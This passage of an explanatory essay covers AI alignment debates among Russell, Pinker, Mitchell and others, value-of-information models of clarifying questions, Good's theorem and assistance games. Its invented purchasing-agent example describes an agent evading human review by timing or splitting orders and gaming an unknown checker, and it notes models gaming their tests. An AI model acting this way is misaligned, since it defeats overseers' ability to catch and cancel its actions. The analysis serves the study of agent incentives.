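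Pinker replied that if the world is too chaotic for people to predict every failure, it is also too chaotic for a machine to predict people well enough to outwit them all. This is a reasonable argument against stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything. It is weaker against failures that don't require great foresight, such as Russell's clicks example.

When Russell repeated that example to Pinker, he attributed to LeCun the explanation that Facebook dropped clicks "because it was the incorrect objective". In the original thread, Russell gave that reason himself. LeCun said only that the company had changed its criteria, though he agreed that designing good objectives is hard.

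Neither Russell nor Pinker expected a catastrophe. Russell said he didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either fix the problem or restrict further development. But he thought engineers avoid disasters by discussing how their designs could fail, as nuclear engineers do. Pinker worried that exotic scenarios would draw attention and talent away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

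### What counts as intelligent

Pinker also argued that a system that avoids idiotic side effects is not AI with extra safeguards, because avoiding them is what intelligence consists of. He was applying Russell's earlier remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is simply what building bridges means. In Pinker's view, an optimiser that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would therefore be unintelligent.

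Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that the machine always behaves as people would wish. By that definition, no intelligent machine can be dangerous, but engineers still need to know how to build one. Earlier in the same conversation, Pinker had quoted the philosopher David Hume to argue that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's position, because it implies that a machine could be very good at achieving a terrible goal. Pinker could reply that intelligence requires balancing many goals at once, but a machine could balance speed, cost and quality well while making paperclips that nobody needs.

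Mitchell disagreed with Hume's separation itself. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), a response to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, she complained that discussions of superhuman AI rested on flawed intuitions about intelligence. She and Russell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in early 2021, where Russell supported the motion that the pursuit of true AI is one of the great existential risks.

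According to the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body, Russell compared AI to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then lost his food and family. A system that maximises clicks likewise treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. Mitchell answered that true AI was a long way off, that seven decades of research had shown it was much harder than people thought, and that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it.

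*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, describes the part of the debate closest to the claim that an AI would ask for clarification. Mitchell contended that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by incomplete instructions. In her view, a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and calling it superintelligent would be a mistake. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue goals that help or harm people, and that it is very hard to state what people consider good in a single objective.

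The listener thought Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligence" to mean two different things. Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. If that were their only disagreement, Mitchell could keep the word, and Russell could describe the same danger as coming from machines that are powerful but not intelligent in her sense.

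Two months after the debate, Mitchell gave reasons that went beyond her definition in an interview with Harris (2021), *Existential risk from AI*. She found it crazy to imagine a superintelligent machine so unaware that humans value human life that it would solve climate change by killing everyone. She argued that human intelligence probably evolved to deal with other people, and that children develop it by growing up in a culture. She suspected that a machine would have to grow up in a similar way to become generally intelligent, and that it would absorb values as it did so. In that case, no machine could become superintelligent without learning what people care about.

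This is a claim about how intelligence develops, and evidence could count against it. Mitchell offered it as a suspicion and said she might be wrong. Language models have since become fairly good at working out what people mean, as Barnett observed of GPT-4, although they learned mainly from text. That weakens the idea that a machine must grow up among people before it can interpret their requests. These models may still lack the kind of general intelligence Mitchell had in mind.

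Even if Mitchell is right about development, the machine wouldn't necessarily do what people want. She said that a child is not a passive learner and has its own autonomy. One reader of the listener's account concluded that people may learn exactly what their parents wanted them to want and still prefer their own desires. When Harris asked whether a superintelligent system might become dangerous because people had raised it badly, Mitchell said that this was possible but very distant. She also accepted as a good counter-argument his suggestion that a machine might reach its goal in a way its designers hadn't anticipated. She compared this to Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors may not have foreseen how much its mining would harm the environment.

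### Later statements

By the end of 2022 Mitchell was treating the interpretation of instructions as an important problem for researchers to solve. Her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with an old computer that had a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When she typed it after an error, the computer tried to guess what she had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often. People tend to give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions, she wrote, and want the machines to follow the intended meaning. The emphasis differs from her position in the debate, where she expected a truly intelligent machine to have that understanding already, but the two positions are compatible. The Santa Fe Institute quotes her view that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. She doubted that inverse reinforcement learning,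 a technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour, had come close to handling a concept like kindness.

A clarifying question doesn't help when an AI fails to carry out a clear instruction. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss her example of ChatGPT, which was asked for a picture of a room without an elephant, produced one with an elephant, and then assured the user that there was no elephant in it. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and couldn't see the image.

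LeCun, Mitchell and Bengio all gave interviews to The Hub, a Canadian publication, before another Munk debate in June 2023. LeCun still saw safety as an engineering problem. He said people would build machines to be subservient, and would not build AI if they couldn't make it safe. But he also called current systems such as ChatGPT intrinsically unsafe, and predicted that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. This is in some tension with his 2019 argument, because companies had already publicly released systems he considered unsafe.

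Mitchell told The Hub that existing AI systems had no desires or agency, and that the only plausible threat to humanity's existence came from people who might misuse them. In 2021 she had instead objected that a superintelligent machine would understand human values. A system without desires has no wish to harm anyone, but it also has no wish to find out what its user meant, so whether it asks for clarification depends on how its developers trained it.

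Bengio was the one who reported a change of mind. In 2019 he called the problem unsolved but thought it reasonable to expect a solution, and he did not expect superhuman AI soon. By 2023, progress from simply using more computing power and data had changed his view of the danger from such AI. He told The Hub that it is very hard to ask a machine to do what people intend, and that a mismatch could lead it to seek survival and control. Such a machine might need to please or fool people to reach its goal.

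## A purchasing agent with a fixed objective: when asking pays

Russell's coffee robot had nothing to gain by asking questions, but other agents with fixed objectives do benefit from asking, and some of their questions look just like attempts to understand the user.

This example and its numbers are invented. An office has a purchasing agent, an AI program that can message staff and place orders with suppliers. Someone tells it to "order the usual paper". The office regularly buys two kinds, white copier paper and heavy cream paper for certificates, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to white and 0.3 to cream. To the user, the right paper is worth 10 points, the wrong paper −20 and no order 0. Asking subtracts 1 point, and the user always answers truthfully.

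### Points for the right paper

Suppose the agent's objective is to earn those same points, so it does well exactly when the user does. Each entry below is the probability of a reading multiplied by the points the order would earn under that reading.

| | User wants white (0.7) | User wants cream (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order white | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Order cream | −14 | 3 | −11 |
| Order nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

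The agent asks first because it can then pick the best entry in each column, which gives 7 + 3 = 10, or 9 after subtracting 1 for the question. If it ordered at once, it would have to commit to one row, and the best row is worth 1.

It stops asking once it is sure enough. Let p be the probability of the likelier reading. Ordering at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, and this passes 9 when p passes 29/30, about 97 per cent. The 30 is the gap between a right order and a wrong one, so the answer is worth 30 times the chance of a mistake. (If p is below 2/3, the agent would rather order nothing than guess, and the answer is worth the full 10.)

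The 97 per cent threshold is right only for these stakes. If the agent lost 2 points instead of 20 for buying the wrong paper, it should stop asking at 92 per cent. If the loss stayed at 20 but each question took away 5 points, it should stop at 83 per cent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to language-model agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a set level, because someone has to retune that level for every task. Their alternative resembles the REVOIR procedure in estimating how much each candidate question would improve the final choice. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping requests from which they had deleted details. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question penalty. In a test that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point each, with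 diagnosing diseases, worth 10, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold when the penalty for asking was low.

The general rule is as follows. Let V(b) be the expected value of the agent's best choice given its beliefs b. A question has possible answers y, each with probability p(y), and each answer would leave the agent with new beliefs b_y. The value of the question is

Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

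and the agent asks when this is greater than the cost of asking. At least one answer must therefore be able to change the agent's choice, and the change must be worth more than the question, by the agent's own objective. An answer can be informative and still fail the test. Suppose the agent asks whether the paper is for the third floor, and the two equally likely answers would move its probability for white to 0.72 or 0.68. It orders white in both cases, expecting 1.6 or 0.4, and the average is the same 1 point it expected before.

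Dong and colleagues define V, the value of a choice, by how well the choice fits the user's true intent, but V could measure any other objective under the same rule.

### Good's theorem

Picking the best entry in each column is never worse than committing to one row. This is the core of a theorem that most people credit to the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the note and the puzzle it answered. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. One probability of Eclipse winning is correct given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another is correct given that fact and many others. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the probability that uses more evidence.

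Good replied that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing as by choosing now, and strictly better unless the same choice would be best whatever it observed. The proof uses the inequality from the omelet example, whose two sides are 10 and 1 for the paper order. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. If each American state gets the tax regime that is best for it, the total is at least as good as under any single national regime.

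Others saw this before Good. Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, but it remained unpublished for decades (*Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, 1990). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's explanation, which may be the simplest: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

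The theorem guarantees only that a free answer won't make things worse in expectation, so a free tip can still turn out to be misleading. The theorem also seems to help the critics of AI risk, since it implies that a rational machine has no reason to avoid a free answer. But an agent needs a stronger reason to ask when asking has even a small drawback.

### When free information can hurt

The theorem assumes that the information is free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it uses up no money, time or opportunities. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in the standard way, using exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that could say only that the chance of white paper is between 0.6 and 0.8. Ahmed and Salow add that it can fail for agents that dislike risk in ways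 the standard theory forbids.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms adds that the agent must expect to draw the right conclusion from what it learns and then to choose well. His counterexample is a compulsive loser, who interprets the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option. The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is a sign of. Suppose a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to leave a visible thousand dollars alone. A follower of this theory may refuse a free look into the box, because they expect to take the thousand after looking, which would be a sign that the box is empty.

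When the questions are put to people, the most important condition is that finding out the answer must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.

A question to a person can change the situation too, because the person may react to it. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two situations they are in, and each gets a payoff of 2. If one player learns the situation and the other knows this, the other switches to a safer move, and the informed player gets at most 1.5. The informed player would have done better to turn down the free information. The purchasing agent can face a similar problem if its manager forgives an unwanted order placed in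 good faith but penalises one placed after a refusal. Asking then exposes the agent to a penalty if the manager refuses and it orders anyway, so it may do better not to ask.

Ahmed and Salow suggest a safer principle, that a rational agent will make its choice *depend* on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, whether or not it learns the answer. For example, the purchasing agent could send the supplier an order form on which the user ticks white or cream, and the right paper would arrive without the agent knowing the color.

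### Points for any delivery

Suppose the agent's knowledge stays the same, but its objective now awards 10 points for any order that arrives, white or cream, and still deducts 1 for a question. Ordering at once earns 10 points and asking first earns 9, so the agent never asks which paper the user wants.

Like the robot that only had to serve an omelet by eight, this agent knows as much about the user as the one that asked. But in its table the entries for white and cream are the same, 7 in one column and 3 in the other, so no answer can change which order is best. Good's theorem holds, with both sides equal to 10. If asking had no downside, the agent would have no preference between asking and not asking, but even the slightest delay would make not asking better.

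The agent may well ask about something else. Suppose only one of two suppliers has paper in stock, and the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first one does. An order to the wrong supplier never arrives and earns nothing. Ordering from the first supplier is now worth 6, and asking the user which supplier has paper is worth 9, so the agent asks. The user might reasonably take this sensible question as a sign that the agent is trying to get the order right.

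### An unknown checker

Suppose a program in the accounts department inspects each order, accepts only one of the two papers, and awards 10 points for that paper and −20 for the other. Nobody has told the agent which paper the program accepts. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to white and 0.3 to cream.

The values are the same as in the first table, but they now depend on the checker's rule instead of the user's wish. Ordering at once is worth 1 and asking about the rule is worth 9, so the agent asks which paper the checker accepts. If the rule is unrelated to what the user wants, the agent gains nothing by asking what the user prefers.

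The agent might also think that the rule and the user's wish agree nine times out of ten. In that case the user's answer is a useful clue. There is a 0.66 chance that the user says "white", and ordering white then contributes 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 5.7 to the total. There is a 0.34 chance that the user says "cream", and ordering cream contributes 0.27 × 10 − 0.07 × 20 = 1.3. That makes 7 in all, or 6 after the cost of asking. An agent that can't find out the rule will therefore ask the user which paper they want, and will follow the answer. From the user's side it behaves exactly like the agent that earns points for the right paper. But if it can ask about the rule directly, it prefers to do that, and if it learns that the rule and the wish disagree, it orders what the checker accepts. (Some language models have done much the same with the tests that score their work.)

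Even research on good clarifying questions needs some way to score the results. In the shopping experiment by Dong and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o scored each purchase by comparing it with the product the shopper was supposed to want. The agents reasoned about shoppers' preferences, not about GPT-4o. But if a developer trained an agent to raise that score, the agent would gain from learning what GPT-4o scores highly, whether or not shoppers care about it.

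### Orders that someone can cancel

Suppose again that any delivered order earns 10, but the office now reviews orders that nobody approved and cancels each of them with probability q. A cancelled order earns 0. Ordering at once is worth 10(1 − q) and asking for approval is worth 9, so the agent asks only if q is above 0.1. If q is 0.3, ordering at once is worth 7, so the agent asks. If q is 0.05, ordering at once is worth 9.5, so it orders without asking.

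This agent asks to avoid being stopped. It benefits from the user's approval but still gains nothing from the choice of paper, so "Shall I go ahead with the paper order?" works as well as "White or cream?" Asked the first question, the user, who is thinking of cream, says yes, and white paper arrives. Asking helps because it changes what an order is worth to the agent, and Good's theorem assumes that asking has no such effect.

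The user's wishes affect the agent's choice more if the user cancels only unwanted orders. Suppose the user notices an unwanted order in time with probability s. Then q is 0.3s, and the agent asks only if the user catches more than a third of unwanted orders. If the user catches 30 per cent, ordering at once is worth 9.1 to the agent and asking is worth 9, so it orders without asking. For the user, being asked would also be worth 9, but an immediate order is worth only 2.8 because the wrong paper gets through about one time in five.

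The agent can also reduce the chance of cancellation. Suppose the user reviews every order before the supplier's van leaves, so that q is 0.3 and asking is the better choice. An express supplier would dispatch the paper within minutes, and the user would catch only one unwanted order in ten. That lowers q to 0.03 and raises the value of ordering at once to 9.7. The agent would choose the express supplier even if it lost another 0.6 points by doing so. The value to the user would fall from 9 to 1.6. Placing the order late on a Friday, or splitting it into amounts too small to attract a review, might work just as well. The off-switch game applies the same calculation to a robot that can act at once or wait for a person who may switch it off.

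Researchers can distinguish these motives formally with a causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's decision, the relevant facts and the agent's score as nodes, joined by arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses the arrows to work out which facts a system could gain from observing and which it could gain from changing. For the agent that earns points for any delivery, no arrow leads from the user's wish to the score, so the agent gains nothing from knowing it. Once the user can cancel, an arrow runs from the user's attention to the cancellation and on to the score. The agent then gains from knowing whether the user is watching and, if it can, from arranging for the user not to watch. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the second kind of motive an instrumental control incentive, meaning that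 the agent can raise its score through the thing it influences.

### Which questions protect the user

The agent that earns points for the right paper has a reason to ask any question whose answer would improve the user's result by more than the cost. An agent that earns points for deliveries, or for passing a check, might ask all of the following:

| Question | When it pays the agent to ask | What it does for the user |
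|---|---|---|
| Which supplier has paper in stock? | When the delivery is uncertain | Brings paper sooner, possibly the wrong kind |
| Which account may I charge? | When it can't order without one | Gives no protection, and lets the agent do more |
| Which paper does the checker accept? | When a checker sets the score | Protects the user only if the rule matches the user's wish |
| Shall I go ahead? | When approval prevents cancellation | Protects the user only if the question names the paper |
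| When do you review orders? | When cancellation depends on someone looking | May help the agent avoid the review |
| Which paper do you want? | When the answer helps predict a check or a cancellation | Protects the user as long as that is true |

Only the last question is directly about what the user wants, and the agent can lose its reason to ask it even if the user's needs stay the same. For example, the office might replace the checker, or the user might go on holiday and stop reviewing orders. The other questions can still help by accident, since someone asked when they review orders may start reviewing them more carefully.

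The agents also differ in how they are penalized for asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize their assistant for the user's effort in the factual-question test. Messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rises steadily with length. An agent that earns points only for deliveries has a reason to avoid interrupting the user only if the interruption delays the order. It might therefore never ask which paper the user wants and still send a dozen messages about stock.

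The two agents respond differently when the office changes how reliably it cancels unwanted orders. If the agent that earns points for the right paper is 95 per cent sure the user wants white, it asks when the user would catch fewer than half of unwanted orders. It stops asking when the user would catch more, because the user will then probably cancel a mistaken order. The agent that earns points for any delivery does the opposite. When it is 70 per cent sure, it starts asking once the user catches more than a third of unwanted orders. A manager who didn't know which agent the office had bought could therefore find out by making orders impossible to cancel for a month and counting the questions about paper. The test works only if the agent believes that nobody can cancel and doesn't suspect a test.

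## Paperclips and staples: a robot that learns what its user wants

The user of the purchasing agent that earned points for the right paper only answered questions. Most people also do things that an assistant can watch, and they may act differently once they know it is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model that includes both facts. This model is the simplest of the assistance games that Russell uses to develop his proposal.

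### The rules of the game

The players are a person and a robot, each with a set of possible actions. The world is always in one of a set of states, and the model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. A number or list of numbers, θ (theta), describes what the person wants. The reward function R(s, a, b; θ) gives the value, to a person with preferences θ, of the person doing a and the robot doing b in state s.

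Before play starts, θ is drawn at random from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible preferences. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At every step, each player acts, sees what the other did, and receives the same reward R, but the robot can't see how large R is. Both try to maximize the total reward.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives three principles that the game expresses mathematically. The machine's only objective must be to satisfy human preferences, it must start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it must treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

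The robot and the person both get more reward when the robot knows more about θ, so nobody has to tell the robot to learn or the person to teach.

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. When the person acts, the robot multiplies its probability for each possible θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It therefore needs both a prior and a model of how people act on their preferences.

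Planning for two players who know different things is normally extremely hard, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In this game, θ is the only thing the players don't both know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can therefore solve the game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. They also proved that, in at least one optimal pair of strategies, the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

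### Two staples or one of each

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with paperclips and staples, and Russell added numbers to their example in *Provably Beneficial AI*. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot has a uniform prior, so it considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. In fact θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

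The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Without the robot, the person would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00, or two paperclips, worth $0.98. Suppose the robot expects people to make whatever they like best, and it sees two staples. It can conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate of θ is 0.25 and it values a staple at 75 cents. It expects $67.50 from 90 staples and $50 from the mixed batch, so it makes the staples. To this person they are worth only 51 cents each, or $45.90 in all.

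| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 2 cents on their own work and ends up 4.08 better off.

The robot can work this out too. For any θ, the three rows come to 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ, so one of each is the person's best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). When the robot sees one of each, it concludes that θ is in that range. Its average estimate is then 0.5, so 90 of one kind looks worth 45, and it makes the mixed batch. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.446 and makes 90 staples. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The robot never finds out that θ is 0.49, but knowing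 this wouldn't change what it makes.

The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them. Such a person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove that acting this way isn't always best in front of a learner. They also ran a simulation in which a robot watched a person move around a grid and then navigated it alone. An efficient person went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching person also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after watching the teacher.

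### Letting the robot ask

The published example doesn't include a question, but it's easy to add one. Suppose the robot has to start work before the person has made anything. Its average estimate of θ is 0.5, so it would make 50 of each, for an expected value of 50. If it first asks, "Which do you prefer?", the two answers are equally likely, and either one leads it to make 90 of the preferred kind, for an expected value of 67.50. Asking raises the expected value by 17.50, so the robot should ask if the interruption costs less than that.

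The robot could do slightly better by offering a third option, "about the same", for people whose θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, since the mixed batch is best for them. It then has a 4/9 chance of hearing "staples" and a 4/9 chance of hearing "paperclips", and in either case making 90 of that item is worth 70 on average. The remaining 1/9 of the time it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. The overall average is 67.78, so the question is now worth 17.78. Asking for the exact value of θ would add nothing, because the robot has only three batches to choose from.

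The same robot may have little reason to ask if it has already watched the person work. Suppose it watched someone make two staples while ignoring it, and it could now ask, "Do you like staples much more, or only a little?" The answer has a 1/9 chance of making the robot switch to the mixed batch, which would then be worth $2.50 more on average, so the question is worth about 28 cents. If the person was teaching the robot instead, the same question is worth a small fraction of a cent. A robot that doesn't ask may therefore have already been taught well.

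Russell, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, lists the robot's incentive to ask questions first among the properties of the game's best solutions. The numbers above show that this incentive varies in strength.

In a 2021 interview, Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, asked Hadfield-Menell why a person who can answer questions shouldn't just write down θ and leave, an idea Filan found rather scary. Hadfield-Menell agreed that this could convey an enormous amount about what the person wants, but called it incredibly brittle, because the robot has to decode the message exactly as the person encoded it. For example, someone whose θ is 0.1 might send "0.1", and the robot might read it as the value of a staple. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 9 to this person, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. Showing the robot what you like conveys less information, but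 it relies only on people tending to do things they like.

### Fixed in form, open in content

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their robot always has the "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". This sounds like a problem for anyone who distinguishes machines with fixed objectives from machines that are uncertain about theirs, because the robot in an assistance game seems to be both.

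The objective is "fixed" in the sense that the robot always aims to maximise R for whatever θ the person has, and nothing the person says will change that aim. But the robot doesn't know θ and has to learn it from the person's answers and actions. Until it does, it can't tell whether 90 staples would be a success.

Three robots in the staples game show the difference. The first is the one described so far. The second has fixed values that its builders chose, 75 cents for staples and 25 for paperclips. The third watches people and adopts their tastes as its own, which is the result of applying inverse reinforcement learning naively. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such a robot would watch people in the morning and learn to want coffee itself. Suppose each robot hears the person say, "I much prefer paperclips."

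| Robot | What counts as success | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the person's θ | Supplies the person values | Makes 90 paperclips for the person |
| Has values its builders wrote in | Staples at 75 cents, paperclips at 25 | Makes 90 staples |
| Takes over the person's tastes | Having paperclips itself | Makes 90 paperclips and keeps them |

All three robots understand the sentence, and they may be equally good at working out what people like. The robot with built-in values could predict the person's complaints about the staples. Before the person spoke, that robot might have been impossible to tell from one that served the person and happened to estimate θ at 0.25, since both would have made 90 staples.

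So it matters more whether a person's answer changes what a system counts as success *for that person* than whether the system is uncertain or has a fixed objective. The argument for asking is missing the premise that the answer does change this, and in the game the reward function makes that premise true.

The assistance game also rules out one of the disasters in the argument over Loosemore's nanny, in which the machine rewired its programmers so that they approved. In the game, θ is set at random before play begins, and no action can change it. A robot that altered the person's tastes would still be rewarded according to the original θ, so it would gain nothing. Real preferences do change, though, and Russell lists as an open problem how to stop machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

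Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a company has to give its employees incentives because they have desires of their own, but that a robot's builders could program in the right reward function if they knew it. In their model, where the reward function is written in directly, misalignment comes entirely from the robot's lack of information. That is a large assumption to make about systems that get their objectives from training, because developers may try to install "serve this person's θ" and end up with something else.

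### Houses in Minecraft

For years, assistance games were difficult to use in practice because their solutions were hard to compute. A planner who works for both players has to choose a complete rule for the person, with an action for every possible θ. With three possible actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the person knows everything to make the problem exponentially smaller, and also dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, early experiments mostly had about ten possible preferences or fewer.

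*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is θ in this game. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Both players earn 1 point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for every mistake.

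The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The assistants learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first and so learns mainly that building loses points. The researchers then added other training signals and rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little, and it built 7 per cent of the house. The change to the reward was small and made for sensible engineering reasons, but it meant that the assistant no longer shared the person's objective. The researchers warned that this change could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

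The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts the type of block that belongs at each position and what the person will do next. Using these predictions, the program simulates sequences of actions, chooses the most promising one, and trains the network on the results. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's work from 200 actions to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so most of the computation can happen before anyone uses the assistant.

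They then compared this approach with the early stages of the standard training for language models. One assistant learned to predict what people would build next, much as a coding autocomplete does. Another also learned to imitate a skilled human helper. A simulated person needed 245 actions to build alone. The two assistants reduced that number by only four or five, while AssistanceZero reduced it by about 65. The comparison has two weaknesses. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert helper. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual last stage of training, in which people rate a model's responses and the model learns to get higher ratings. They explained that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

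Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

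The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it never asked anything. The experiment shows that a system can learn to use people's behaviour and corrections when its reward depends on what they want, but it doesn't show that such a system asks questions. The researchers also knew θ exactly because they had assigned each house, so during training a program could compare every block with the plan.

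A language model's users have no such plan for a program to check. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task description, while another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions when tasks are too complicated to explain in a message or two. They also expect it to have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't improve the judge's verdict. But the assistant would serve the user only as far as the judge's verdicts did, like the purchasing agent with an unknown checker.

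### Asking in words

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, plays an assistance game in conversation without training an assistant for it. Here θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language, and the possible actions include messages. REVOIR works from five guesses at θ and five draft questions at a time, so it simulates 25 exchanges before deciding whether to ask.

One ambiguous factual question in the test was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has had several film and television versions. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in conversations that ended with the assistant's first answer and in conversations where the user could correct it.

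| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Model decides for itself whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until confident enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |

An assistant that was shown the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62, so clarification could have raised scores only modestly. REVOIR scored about the same as the model that decided for itself, while asking at most half as many questions. It used more computation, around 10,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per conversation, compared with 2,600. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked when it decided for itself, and its answers were worse as a result.

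When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, listed the actors from four different versions instead of guessing which one was meant or asking. Answers like this scored better than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the judge didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation works for film trivia, but an assistant cooking an omelet has to choose one.

In the ADAPT kitchen, REVOIR scored 56 per cent with users it had no information about. A model specially trained to ask questions scored 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR's score depended partly on examples of other users' preferences, and fell to 49.5 per cent without them. The examples gave it a better prior, since knowing what other people want at breakfast helps an assistant decide which possibilities to consider.

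The assistant that produced these results looked only one question ahead. It also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't discover halfway through that it needed to know something else.

### A model of the person

Each of these systems depends on an assumption about how people behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in their grid simulation. A robot that assumed people move at random learned nothing from watching them. If it assumed they always choose the perfect path, it couldn't distinguish between the many sets of preferences that lead to the same path. It did best when it assumed people are fairly good at getting what they want but make some mistakes.

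Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people, who had finished 25 per cent of a house after three minutes. In the same time, builders trained purely to maximise the reward had finished about 80 per cent, and builders that only imitated recordings of people had finished about 9 per cent. The closest match combined imitation with planning and reached 26 per cent. The researchers chose a builder of this type to train their assistant. Assistants trained with the purely reward-maximising builders did worst when paired with other kinds of builder.

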